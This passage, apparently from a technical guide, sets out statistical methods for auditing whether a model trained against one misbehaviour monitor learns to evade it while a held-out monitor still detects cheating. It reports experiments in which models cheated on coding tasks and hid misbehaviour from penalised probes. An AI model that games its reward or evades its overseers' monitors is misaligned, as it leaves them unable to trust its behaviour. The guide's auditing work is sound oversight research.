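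One of their runs produced a harmless decoupling. The penalised probe flagged about 60% of episodes at the start and almost none by the end, but the model never cheated, so all the flags were false positives. If an auditor had held out a monitor with few false positives, the gap would have been close to 60 points. The penalised score did improve more than the behaviour, which had been fine from the start.

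### Control runs

Monitors can lose accuracy during reinforcement learning even if the model is not penalised for triggering them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a model's internal representations drift with or without a penalty from a detector, and concluded that the penalty does not cause the drift. Wong and colleagues disagree, because in their runs the internal change was concentrated around the penalised layer.

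A control run, which penalises no monitor, lets an auditor measure the penalty's effect in a given audit. Suppose that in the running example's control run, A falls by 0.3 points and B by 0.1. The control gap is 0.2 points, so the penalty accounts for the other 0.3 points of the original 0.5-point gap. Subtracting the control gap adds the control run's random error to the audited run's, so the result is less precise than either gap alone.

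If the episodes are labelled, the auditor can also estimate β from a control run. Suppose both monitors catch 80% of bad episodes before training. In the audited run, A's recall falls to 30% and B's to 60%. In the control run, both fall to 75%. The penalty therefore lowered A's recall by 45 points and B's by 15, so β is 15/45, or about 0.33, and the auditor needs 2.25 times as many episodes as without spillover.

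However, a model trained without the penalty may misbehave much more, and in different ways. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, which adapted the same coding environment as Aether's experiment, the control model cheated in 98% of its final episodes, while three of the penalised runs ended with rates between 9% and 16%. The cheating in one group may be easier for a monitor to recognise than the cheating in the other, regardless of how the penalty affected the monitor's accuracy.

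The researchers had not kept the control run's step-by-step results, so they could not re-analyse the point at which cheating took over. An auditor who archives the control transcripts can return to them later and apply a new monitor.

### Other checks on the held-out monitor

Using several held-out monitors is safer than using one, especially if they work in different ways. *Learning to Be Monitored* trains each model with one judge and evaluates the same checkpoint with three other monitors. But agreement between similar monitors is weak evidence. The three held-out judges in the table above lost almost the same amount of accuracy, so their agreement would have falsely reassured an auditor. A language model and a probe are less likely to fail together, and if their scores diverge, the auditor knows that at least one has changed.

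Each monitor also has to work in the setting where the auditor will use it. One of Zhou and Tao's probes had the best AUROC of the monitors they tried, 0.775, in a test before training. During training, the software applied the probe at a different position in the text, and from the first recorded step onwards its score was about one billionth. A held-out monitor with this fault could never show a fall, so the gap would equal A's entire fall and the audit would raise a false alarm whenever the model improved. Running the monitor on a few known good and bad episodes in the audit's own software should expose the problem.

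Fresh human labels provide a check that does not depend on any monitor. Reviewers should label a random subsample of the trained model's episodes without seeing the monitors' scores. The subsample must include episodes that neither monitor flagged, because if both monitors have become worse at detecting misbehaviour, the cases they both miss will be among those episodes. Small subsamples give imprecise estimates. When Wong and colleagues had people check the automatic grader in their medical task, they agreed with it on 96% of 50 answers, but the 95% interval ran from 86.5% to 98.9%.

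In some tasks a program can do the labelling. Zhou and Tao ran each solution against extra tests that the reward did not use, and found heavy cheating behind some of their near-zero readings. They acknowledge that a program with enough memorised answers could pass the extra tests too, so passing them does not rule out cheating.

If the labels show that B's scores have shifted, the auditor can recalibrate B by resetting its threshold to restore the old false-positive rate. Aether's results suggest that this would often restore recall too. The auditor should still calculate the gap with the original thresholds, because changing only B's threshold would itself change the gap. The auditor can use the recalibrated B to estimate how much misbehaviour remains.

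Auditors can also fit a new probe after training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models directly against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. When the researchers left the harmfulness probes unchanged, the training loss went to zero while the models continued to comply with harmful requests. When they kept updating the probes during training, behaviour improved, and new probes fitted afterwards still worked. For harmfulness, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty, they had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original models.

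This is good evidence that the models' internals still contained the information. It is weaker evidence that a refitted probe would catch the trained model's own misbehaviour, because the researchers fitted and tested these probes on existing labelled examples. An auditor would need to test a refitted probe on episodes the trained model produced.

Finally, B is held out only as long as nobody uses its results to shape the model. A developer who chooses a checkpoint or a penalty weight because B's score looks better is selecting for low scores on B, even though B never enters the reward. The auditor should therefore record who has seen B's scores, when, and what they decided afterwards. *Learning to Be Monitored* avoids one such leak by choosing checkpoints according to the training reward on separate validation data, without using the three evaluation monitors.

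The record should also list the data behind each monitor, including the training runs that supplied it. Wong and colleagues built a probe from the outputs of three unmonitored runs and then penalised it in new training. When they reused the three original random seeds, changes inside the model had no effect on the probe's score. With seven new seeds, such changes lowered the score by 0.32 on average. An auditor who had checked only the original seeds would have thought the probe was stable.

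## Setting the false-alarm budget and the rule for declaring divergence

Even with a trustworthy held-out monitor, an auditor needs a rule for deciding when a gap is large enough to act on. Before seeing any data, the auditor should decide, in order, the smallest gap that matters, how serious a false alarm would be, how serious a miss would be, and the significance level α. This is the probability that the audit raises an alarm when the true gap is zero, and its choice depends on the other three decisions. At α = 5%, an auditor running 20 audits a year should expect about one false alarm a year even if no run decouples. Extra monitors and repeated checks must share the same false-alarm budget.

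### The smallest gap that matters

No test can show that a gap is exactly zero, so the auditor has to choose a margin, the largest gap that is small enough to ignore. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, which patients rate by marking a 100-millimetre line. Researchers treat 9 mm as the smallest difference that matters because patients report feeling slightly better at that point. An auditor can similarly tie the margin to harm. If a model will handle a million tasks a day, a gap of 0.5 percentage points could mean 5,000 bad episodes a day that A's improvement has hidden.

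Drug trials suggest an upper limit for the margin. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the margin can be no larger than the established drug's whole benefit over a placebo, because otherwise a useless drug could pass. Researchers usually choose a smaller margin so that the new drug has to keep a worthwhile part of that benefit.

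Suppose a developer expects the penalty to lower A's flag rate by 1.5 points. Ruling out a gap of 1.5 points would show only that some of the fall was real. If the developer wants to show that at least two-thirds of the fall was real, the margin should be 0.5 points. If half of A's spurious fall also spills over to B, the margin should be 0.25 points.

### From costs to a significance level

A false alarm can needlessly halt an expensive training run, and staff who have dealt with several may start ignoring them. After a miss, the developer goes on trusting a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour. The two errors may harm different people. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) describes the same conflict in environmental studies, where a false alarm hurts an industry's business and a miss damages the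 environment. An industry that designs its own studies therefore has a reason to keep their power low. So does a developer that audits itself, which is a good reason to let somebody outside the training team help decide how much weight to give each error.

The costs determine how strong the evidence must be. The likelihood ratio measures that strength: it is the probability of the observed result if the gap is the smallest that matters, divided by its probability if the gap is zero. Let π be the share of runs that decouple, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. For a given result, the expected cost of raising an alarm is proportional to (1 − π) × P(result if no gap) × F. The expected cost of staying silent is proportional to π × P(result if gap) × M. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

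P(result if gap) / P(result if no gap) > [(1 − π)/π] × [F/M]

Nowak's *Introduction to Detection Theory* (2011) derives this threshold and shows that no other rule has a lower expected loss. If one run in ten decouples and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9.

The next table converts such thresholds into significance levels, assuming that the estimated gap is normally distributed and that the auditor has enough episodes for 80% power at a one-sided α of 5%.

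| Runs that decouple | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | α | Power | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 10.7% | 89% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 | 1.7% | 64% | 81% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 11.5% | 90% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.9 | 1.5% | 63% | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.99 | 10.8% | 89% | 8% |

An audit need not use the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Lakens and Maier (2025), in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, trace the pairing of 5% with 80% power to a convention in psychology that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Many auditors would consider a miss worse than a false alarm. Even if the two are equally bad, a different α can produce fewer errors overall. In Lakens and Maier's example of 2,000 studies, half of them with a real effect, 5% with 80% power produces 250 errors, while raising α to 10% produces 222.

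Keeping α at 5% also strikes a different balance between the two errors at each sample size. According to Journal of Ecology Blog's *Evidence that study-specific optimal α levels offer substantial benefits over using α=0.05* (2012), Canada's environmental monitoring programme implicitly weighted the two errors inconsistently by using 5% throughout. In a very large audit, a 5% threshold can even trigger an alarm when the evidence favours no gap. Suppose the auditor above collects four times as many episodes and the margin is 0.5 points. An estimated gap of 0.17 points is then enough to trigger an alarm, yet that result is about 66 times more likely if the true gap is zero than if it is 0.5. Lakens and Maier propose lowering α as the sample grows.

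### How often an alarm is right

Far fewer than 95% of alarms can be right even when α is 5%. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 training runs with 80% power, and 100 of them have decoupled. The audit catches 80 of those and raises 45 false alarms among the other 900, so 80 of the 125 alarms, or 64%, are right. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, uses the same figures for drug trials.

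If only 10 of the 1,000 runs have decoupled, the audit catches 8 and raises about 50 false alarms, so 14% of its alarms are correct. Colquhoun gets this result for a screening test for mild cognitive impairment, which affects about 1% of the population, and calls the test useless. Lowering α to 0.5% cuts the false alarms to about 5 and raises the share of correct alarms to 62%.

| Runs that decouple | Alarms right at α = 5% | Alarms right at α = 0.5% |
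|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 62% |

These figures assume 80% power. Keeping that power at the stricter level takes about 1.9 times as many episodes. With the original number of episodes, power drops to 46%, and if one run in a hundred decouples, 48% of alarms are correct. Lower power makes alarms less reliable at any α. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* calculates that with 30% power, α = 5% and one in ten tested effects real, 40% of positive results are correct.

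This calculation requires an assumption about how often runs decouple. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, call Colquhoun's assumption of 10% "wholly unrealistic" for experimental science, but admit that they don't know the true figure either. Auditors have the same problem. The experiments in which models learned to evade monitors used tasks that made cheating easy, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary runs decouple. An auditor should therefore report how reliable an alarm would be at several plausible rates.

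The figures also average over weak and strong alarms. In *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2017), Colquhoun calculates how strongly a single result supports a real effect. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. A p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds of a real effect by only about 3. If one run in ten decouples, an alarm that only just reaches 5% therefore has about a 25% chance of being right. A p-value of 0.001 in a well-powered study multiplies the odds by almost 100, but at the same one-in-ten rate the alarm still has an 8% chance of being false.

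### Three verdicts instead of two

An audit that can only pass or fail a run will pass it if the audit is too small to find anything. Mudge and colleagues discuss a study that compared tadpole numbers in 8 lakes that had never held fish and 3 from which people had removed the fish. The author found 29.6 tadpoles per 10 metres of shore in the first group and 10.1 in the second, but considered the difference non-significant because the p-value was 0.14. With so few lakes, the study had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, so the lakes in the second group may well have had far fewer tadpoles despite the non-significant result.

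A better rule is to compare a confidence interval for the gap with both zero and the margin. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end.

- Diverged: the interval lies above zero, and its upper end reaches the margin.
- Within the margin: the upper end is below the margin.
- Undetermined: the interval contains both zero and the margin.

The table below applies this rule with a margin of 0.5 points and about the same share of discordant episodes as the running example.

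| Estimated gap (points) | Episodes per checkpoint | 90% interval (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.26 to 0.74 | Diverged |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | −0.03 to 1.03 | Undetermined |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | −0.43 to 0.63 | Undetermined |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | −0.14 to 0.34 | Within the margin |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Within the margin |

In the last row, the gap is probably real but too small to matter, and the auditor should report both findings. A verdict of "diverged" doesn't prove that the gap exceeds the margin; the interval in the first row, for example, includes gaps as small as 0.26 points.

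The lower end of the interval sets the false-alarm rate, which is the α chosen earlier, and the upper end limits the chance of clearing a run whose gap is large enough to matter. These two error rates can differ. For drugs, the FDA and the EMA, the European regulator, both recommend a 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of the second error.

The choice of margin can decide the conclusion. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* re-examines two experiments in which the source of advice had no significant effect on jurors. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, the first experiment showed that any effect was too small to matter. The second had an estimate of −0.10 and a p-value of 0.051 for the same test, so its result was inconclusive, but it would have passed with a margin of 0.25.

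### The price of showing that nothing changed

Using the upper end of the interval amounts to a non-inferiority test, which can rule out a harmful difference in one direction. An equivalence test can rule out differences in both directions, usually by running two one-sided tests and requiring both to succeed. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains this method for psychologists. An auditor looking for decoupling needs only the non-inferiority test, because the danger is that A falls further than B. If B falls much further than A, the auditor should check B for a fault.

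Suppose an auditor wants to show that B's recall, which was 0.90 before training, has not fallen by more than 0.05. If recall has not changed at all, the number of labelled bad episodes needed at each checkpoint, with a one-sided α of 5% and 80% power, is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 445

The first two numbers are the bell-curve values for α and power. Halving the margin to 0.025 would require about 1,780 labelled bad episodes at each checkpoint, because the requirement grows with the inverse square of the margin. If recall has actually fallen to 0.88, the auditor has to distinguish a fall of 0.02 from one of 0.05, which takes about 1,340. An equivalence test with the original margin of 0.05 would take about 617. With only 50 at each checkpoint, the auditor could measure the same recall both times and still not rule out a fall of nearly 10 percentage points.

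### The audit of compressed language models

Companies compress language models by storing their weights with fewer bits, and often describe the loss of quality as negligible. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals and tested for equivalence within a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy. Among 1,398 comparisons of older models, 4.9% showed equivalence, 26.5% showed a detectable difference, and 69.2% showed neither. Among 309 comparisons of newer models, 77.7% showed neither. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because 11 comparisons showed both a detectable difference and equivalence, as in the last row of the table of verdicts.

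A small difference can also hide large changes that cancel out. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of them it got different questions right. Likewise, if the shares of episodes flagged only by monitor A and only by monitor B both rose from 0.5% to 2%, the gap between the monitors would stay at zero while they disagreed four times as often. The auditor should therefore report both shares alongside the gap.

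Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. The plan, fixed in advance, was to label a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if it rested on fewer test questions than an equivalence test would need. This label is useful because it applies to the evidence and doesn't imply that the claim is false. None of the 16 sources had stated a margin, and five reported too little to assess. Of the other 11, only the paper on GPTQ, a compression method, used too few questions for the 2-point margin that Singh had registered. It used 1,838, and Singh's formula required 2,010. This result depends on Singh's estimate that the two models disagree on 13.0% of questions. If the true rate were below 11.9%, 1,838 questions would have been enough.

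The plan allowed a margin stated in a claim's source to replace the 2 points. Singh used each source's largest reported change in accuracy as that margin, which was a mistake because a measured result is not a tolerance chosen beforehand. This raised the count of underpowered claims from one to five, and later four, a figure that stood for ten days before Singh withdrew it. The plan did not prevent the mistake, but it made the mistake possible to identify and correct, because readers could compare the analysis with a dated text.

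Singh's sample sizes are also too small for an equivalence test, which has to succeed in both directions, because they come from the formula for a non-inferiority test. With that many questions, two equally accurate models would pass about 60% of the time instead of the stated 80%. Reaching 80% would take about 39% more questions. The other ten claims rest on enough questions to meet this higher requirement.

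An auditor of training runs can make Singh's original mistake more easily, because nobody else may see the plan. In the first row of the verdict table, raising the margin to 0.8 after seeing the data would change "diverged" to "within the margin". *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) lists flexible definitions and financial interests among the reasons published findings are often wrong, and a developer auditing its own model has both. The auditor should record the margin, α, thresholds and sample size with a date before training starts, and add any later change as a dated amendment.

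### Calibrating the null

An auditor also needs to know the distribution of gaps that occur when the two scores have not decoupled, called the null distribution. A standard formula calculates it from the number of episodes but leaves out differences between training runs.

Those differences can be larger than the sampling error. In a controlled experiment, Singh compressed models by two methods and repeated the compression with five random samples of calibration text. In 5 of 8 comparisons, changing the sample reversed which method scored better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores varied between samples by 1.6 to 5.9 times the sampling error from the choice of questions. If gaps varied between training runs to the same degree, an auditor who used the formula with α = 5% would raise false alarms in roughly 19% to 39% of runs. These figures may not carry over from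 compression to reinforcement learning, but an auditor has no reason to assume that training runs vary less.

Control runs estimate this variation directly. With 19 controls, an audited run that has not decoupled and is otherwise like them has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest gap. Few developers can afford 19 controls, and an α of 0.5% would take 199. If the gaps follow a bell curve, five controls are enough to set a rougher threshold at their average gap plus 2.3 times their standard deviation. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.645 because the standard deviation is itself uncertain with so few runs.

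Control runs can miss false alarms caused by differences in monitor sensitivity. These differences can produce a gap when misbehaviour really falls, which may not happen in a control run. The auditor has to check sensitivity separately with labelled episodes.

Comparing pairs of untouched monitors requires no extra training. Suppose an auditor holds out five monitors and calculates the gap for each of the ten pairs. No penalty acted directly on any of the five, so these gaps come from chance, drift and spillover. If they range from −0.4 to 0.4 points, a gap of 0.5 between A and B is weak evidence of decoupling. If none exceeds 0.1 in either direction, the same gap is much stronger evidence. However, the ten gaps are not independent, and the choice of pairs matters. Two language models with similar instructions will make similar mistakes, so their gap will be too small to calibrate a comparison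 between a language model and a probe. If spillover affects the held-out monitors unequally, the gaps will be too large, and the auditor may miss real decoupling.

The measuring software has to stay the same throughout the audit. Singh changed only the rule that extracted a model's final answer from its text, and the model's measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Auditors can look for such faults by comparing two versions of a system that should behave identically. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a statistical test of this kind to find bugs after a change in the software that runs a model, and reports that the test can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3%.

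### Testing whether the alarm can fire

An audit that finds no divergence is reassuring only if it would have detected a real one. The FDA calls this ability to detect a real difference assay sensitivity, and notes in its regulations that if two drugs perform alike, either both worked or neither did. Similarly, if the trained-against and held-out scores fall together, the model may have improved, or both monitors may have stopped working.

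To test whether the audit can detect a real gap, the developer trains a copy of the model to evade A, for example by rewarding it for getting past the monitor, and audits this deliberately degraded run in full. A gap of 20 points is a poor test because even a weak audit will detect it. The auditor can create a smaller gap by mixing episodes from the degraded and control runs. If the degraded run has a gap of 2 points and the control run has none, a sample with a quarter of its episodes from the degraded run has an expected gap of 0.5 points.

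The auditor can repeat the audit on 20 separate mixed samples and count the alarms. An audit with 80% power will raise at least 13 alarms about 97% of the time, while one with 40% power will do so about 2% of the time. Because all the samples come from the same degraded run, a success shows that the audit can detect that run's form of evasion but may be little evidence that it can detect others.

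### Matching the response to the evidence

The loss from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. A recheck uses some computing time, an investigation takes days of reviewers' time, and a halt can idle an entire training cluster. Each response therefore needs its own threshold. Suppose one run in a hundred decouples, any of the three responses would prevent the same harm, and the loss from a miss is 100 times the loss from a recheck, 10 times the loss from an investigation and equal to the loss from a halt. With the sample size assumed earlier and a margin of 0.5 points, the thresholds are as follows.

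| Response | Likelihood ratio needed | Estimated gap that triggers it (points) | α | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck with fresh episodes | 0.99 | 0.25 | 10.8% | 89% |
| Investigate | 9.9 | 0.44 | 1.5% | 63% |
| Halt | 99 | 0.62 | 0.1% | 27% |

Only 8% of rechecks would be of runs that had really decoupled. This is acceptable because a recheck takes little effort, as long as staff know in advance that most rechecks will find nothing. A single batch of episodes would justify a halt in only 27% of decoupled runs, but the auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios from separate batches. Two ratios of 10 give 100, which is enough to justify a halt.

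A simpler rule is to investigate only if both the first test and a planned recheck exceed the 5% threshold. This lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.25% and the power to 64%. If one run in a hundred decouples, 72% of the resulting investigations would be justified, compared with 14% after a single test. The auditor must fix the size of the recheck beforehand, because collecting episodes until the recheck exceeds the threshold would raise the false-alarm rate.

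Fresh episodes reduce only the sampling error. If B has started to flag harmless episodes, it will flag them in the second batch too, so an investigation still needs human labels. The plan should also name the person who can halt a run and specify what the developer will do after an undetermined verdict, such as collect more episodes or continue training without claiming that A's score shows an improvement.

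## Sample size for one comparison

The verdicts in the last section depend on the auditor having collected enough episodes. The number needed depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect, the significance level α, the power, and how much the estimated gap varies by chance. The calculations below use a one-sided α of 5% and 80% power, although the relative harm of false alarms and missed gaps may justify a different α.

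### Two monitors, two batches

A developer may record monitor A's flags during training and run monitor B, which costs more, on a separate batch. Suppose each batch has n episodes. A flag rate with true value p then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Chance errors in separate batches are independent, so the variances add up:

Variance of the gap = [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / n

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the gap. The audit raises an alarm when the estimated gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time if the true gap is zero. To raise an alarm 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. The true gap, δ, must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. Solving for n gives

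n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / δ²

The first factor depends only on the two error rates the auditor will accept. The bracketed term is the noise that one episode from each batch contributes. Because the formula divides by δ², halving the gap quadruples the required sample size.

In the running example, A flags 0.5% of episodes after training and B flags 1.0%. If the auditor already knows that both monitors flagged the same share before training, the calculation is

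n = 6.18 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.005² ≈ 3,680

The auditor needs about 3,680 episodes for each monitor, or 7,360 in all.

### Two monitors, one batch

Auditors can usually do better by running both monitors on the same episodes. Give an episode +1 if only B flags it, −1 if only A does, and 0 if the monitors agree. The average of these numbers is the gap. If b is the share of episodes that only B flags and c the share that only A flags, one episode's variance is b + c − (b − c)². The squared term is tiny when flags are rare, and leaving it out gives

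n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

With b = 0.8% and c = 0.3%, n is 6.18 × 0.011 / 0.005², or about 2,720. *When LLMs get significantly worse* uses the same reasoning to compare a compressed model with its original.

The matching significance test is McNemar's test, published in 1947, which uses only the discordant episodes. If there is no gap, each discordant episode is equally likely to be flagged by B alone or by A alone. A batch of 2,720 episodes should contain about 30 discordant ones, 22 flagged by B alone and 8 by A alone. With no gap, B alone would flag 20 or more of the 30 only 4.9% of the time, so 20 would be enough for an alarm. A split of 22 to 8 has a p-value of 0.008.

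The reduction in sample size from pairing depends on how often the two monitors flag the same episodes. In the next table, both flag rates are fixed and only the overlap varies.

| Episodes that both monitors flag | Discordant episodes | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 3,710 |
| 0.005% (overlap by chance alone) | 1.49% | 3,680 |
| 0.2% (running example) | 1.1% | 2,720 |
| 0.4% | 0.7% | 1,730 |
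| 0.5% (B flags everything A flags) | 0.5% | 1,240 |

If the monitors overlap only by chance, pairing doesn't change the number of episodes needed per monitor, but the auditor generates half as many in total because both monitors score each one. Choosing a B that closely resembles A could save more episodes, but the spillover described earlier would probably shrink the gap itself.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, and calls the gain in precision free. The gain is larger for compressed models than for monitors. *When LLMs get significantly worse* describes a typical comparison in which each model answers about half the questions correctly and the two differ on 10%. Pairing reduces the variance to about a fifth of its unpaired value in that case, but only to about three quarters in the running example.

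Questions on which the two models agree add nothing to the test, so *When LLMs get significantly worse* also recommends dropping those on which the models are unlikely to differ. It reports cutting one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative questions. Suppose half of an auditor's tasks never produce a discordant episode. Without them, the gap is 1.0 point and the discordant share is 2.2%, so 1,360 episodes are enough. But a model under a penalty may start to misbehave in tasks where it previously did not, and an auditor who has dropped those tasks could miss the change. The gap measured on the smaller set also describes only the tasks that remain.

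### Estimating the gap before training

So far the auditor knew the starting gap exactly. Normally it has to be estimated too, and its chance error adds to the total. Before training, A alone and B alone each flagged 0.5% of episodes, a discordant share of 1.0%. Adding this to the 1.1% after training gives

n = 6.18 × (0.010 + 0.011) / 0.005² ≈ 5,190

episodes at each checkpoint. McNemar's test in its simple form no longer applies, because the auditor is now comparing two splits of discordant episodes. An ordinary test of the difference between the two average scores does the job.

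Pairing matters more here because the monitors agreed on most of their flags before training. If the monitors scored separate batches, each would need about 13,370 episodes at each checkpoint.

The original model remains available, so the auditor can measure the starting gap with a larger batch. With 50,000 episodes before training, about 2,860 afterwards are enough. Using the same tasks at both checkpoints also reduces the number of episodes needed if the monitors tend to disagree about a task in the same way before and after training, because some of the noise then cancels out. A correlation of 0.2 between each task's scores at the two checkpoints would lower the number from 5,190 to about 4,160 per checkpoint.

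### The smallest gap a sample can find

An auditor with a fixed budget can turn the formula round to find the minimum detectable gap:

δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(V / n)

V is the variance per episode, which is 0.011 if the starting gap is known and 0.021 if it has to be estimated. The table assumes the same discordant shares as the running example.

| Episodes at each checkpoint | Minimum detectable gap, starting gap known (points) | Minimum detectable gap, starting gap estimated (points) |
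|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.17 | 1.61 |
| 5,000 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 50,000 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

With 5,000 episodes at each checkpoint, the auditor can just about find the running example's gap of 0.5 points.

The gap of 1.17 points in the first row is impossible, because a gap cannot exceed the share of discordant episodes, which the calculation assumes is 1.1%. With 500 episodes, the auditor should expect only five or six discordant ones. The exact form of McNemar's test, which uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the bell curve, cannot raise an alarm with fewer than five discordant episodes. With exactly five, it can raise one only if B alone flagged all of them. With 500 episodes, the test would detect the running example's gap about 13% of the time.

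The usual error bars are inaccurate in small samples for the same reason. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations with a known true accuracy and found that, with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point, as if there were no uncertainty. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian one. Miller recommends the usual error bars, but the two papers agree about tests with thousands of questions.

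Bowyer and colleagues mention "a few hundred datapoints" in their title but decline to name a sample size above which the usual method is safe. An auditor has an extra reason to distrust any such threshold, because the paper's simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, whereas monitor A flags 0.5% of episodes after training, or about five in 1,000. The number of discordant episodes is a better guide than the total number of episodes to whether the bell-curve approximation is reliable.

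### Episodes that come in groups

The formulas assume that each episode is an independent draw. Reinforcement learning often breaks this assumption, because the model attempts the same task many times. Wong and colleagues, for instance, trained on 16 tasks at each step, with 16 attempts at each. If a task encourages a form of cheating that only B detects, many of its 16 attempts may be discordant.

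The design effect measures the cost. For groups of m episodes, it is

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0, grouping doesn't increase the required sample size, but if ρ is 1, all the episodes in a group give the same result and each group counts as one episode. With 16 attempts per task and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.5, which raises the required number of episodes from 5,190 to about 13,000.

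Ignoring groups can make error bars far too short. In Miller's calculations with Anthropic models, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%, so an auditor has to measure ρ for the tasks being used.

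In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the design effect on real evaluation results from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics questions in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. A score based on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

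The simple formula, with ρ estimated from other questions, predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8. On held-out questions, the standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited number of templates, but the 100-template samples included a large share of those available, which made their estimates unusually precise. After correcting for this, Qiu predicted the increase almost exactly. An auditor whose training environment has only a few hundred tasks should make the same correction if the audit is meant to describe only that environment.

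More attempts at each task help only up to a point. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) splits the variance of a score from n tasks with k attempts each into two parts:

Variance = (between-task variance)/n + (within-task variance)/(nk)

Extra attempts at the same task reduce only the variance between attempts, not the variance between tasks. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half, but further answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds. An auditor who can run 5,190 episodes should therefore use 5,190 different tasks once each, if that many exist.

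Some errors do not shrink with repetition. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the choice of model, temperature (how random its answers are) and scoring method affects every observation in the same way. If different instructions would have made monitor B flag 1.2% of episodes instead of 1.0%, scoring a million episodes with the original instructions would not reveal the difference. The auditor has to repeat part of the audit with other reasonable instructions and report how much the gap changes.

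According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An audit with that fault and a nominal α of 5% would raise false alarms 16% to 26% of the time.

### The training run as the unit

Training runs are groups too, and usually the most important ones. Two runs with the same penalty can differ because one stumbled on a way round the monitor and the other did not. The variance formula applies again, with k runs in place of tasks and m episodes from each:

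Variance of the average gap = (between-run variance)/k + (within-run variance)/(km)

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 episodes, 1,000 from each of ten runs. With ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so the effective sample size is about 910 independent episodes. Collecting more episodes from the same ten runs hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 10/0.01 = 1,000.

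Because flags are so rare, even a ρ of 0.01 corresponds to large differences between runs. The next table gives the between-run standard deviation of the true gap for several values of ρ, using the running example's variance after training and a known starting gap.

| ρ | Standard deviation of the gap between runs (points) | Independent episodes that 10,000 are worth | Minimum detectable average gap (points) |
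|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 9,090 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 5,000 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 910 | 0.86 |

The last figure is slightly too optimistic because an auditor with ten runs also has to estimate how much the runs differ. Even so, the table shows that an auditor should think about run-to-run variation in percentage points, because its size is easier to judge that way than as a ρ.

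Wong and colleagues use the run as the unit of analysis. They count a run as cheating if cheating responses outnumber correct ones or if its answers have largely broken down, and they report the share of cheating runs among the ten in each condition. This reflects the amount of evidence fairly, but comparing ten runs with ten others can establish only large effects.

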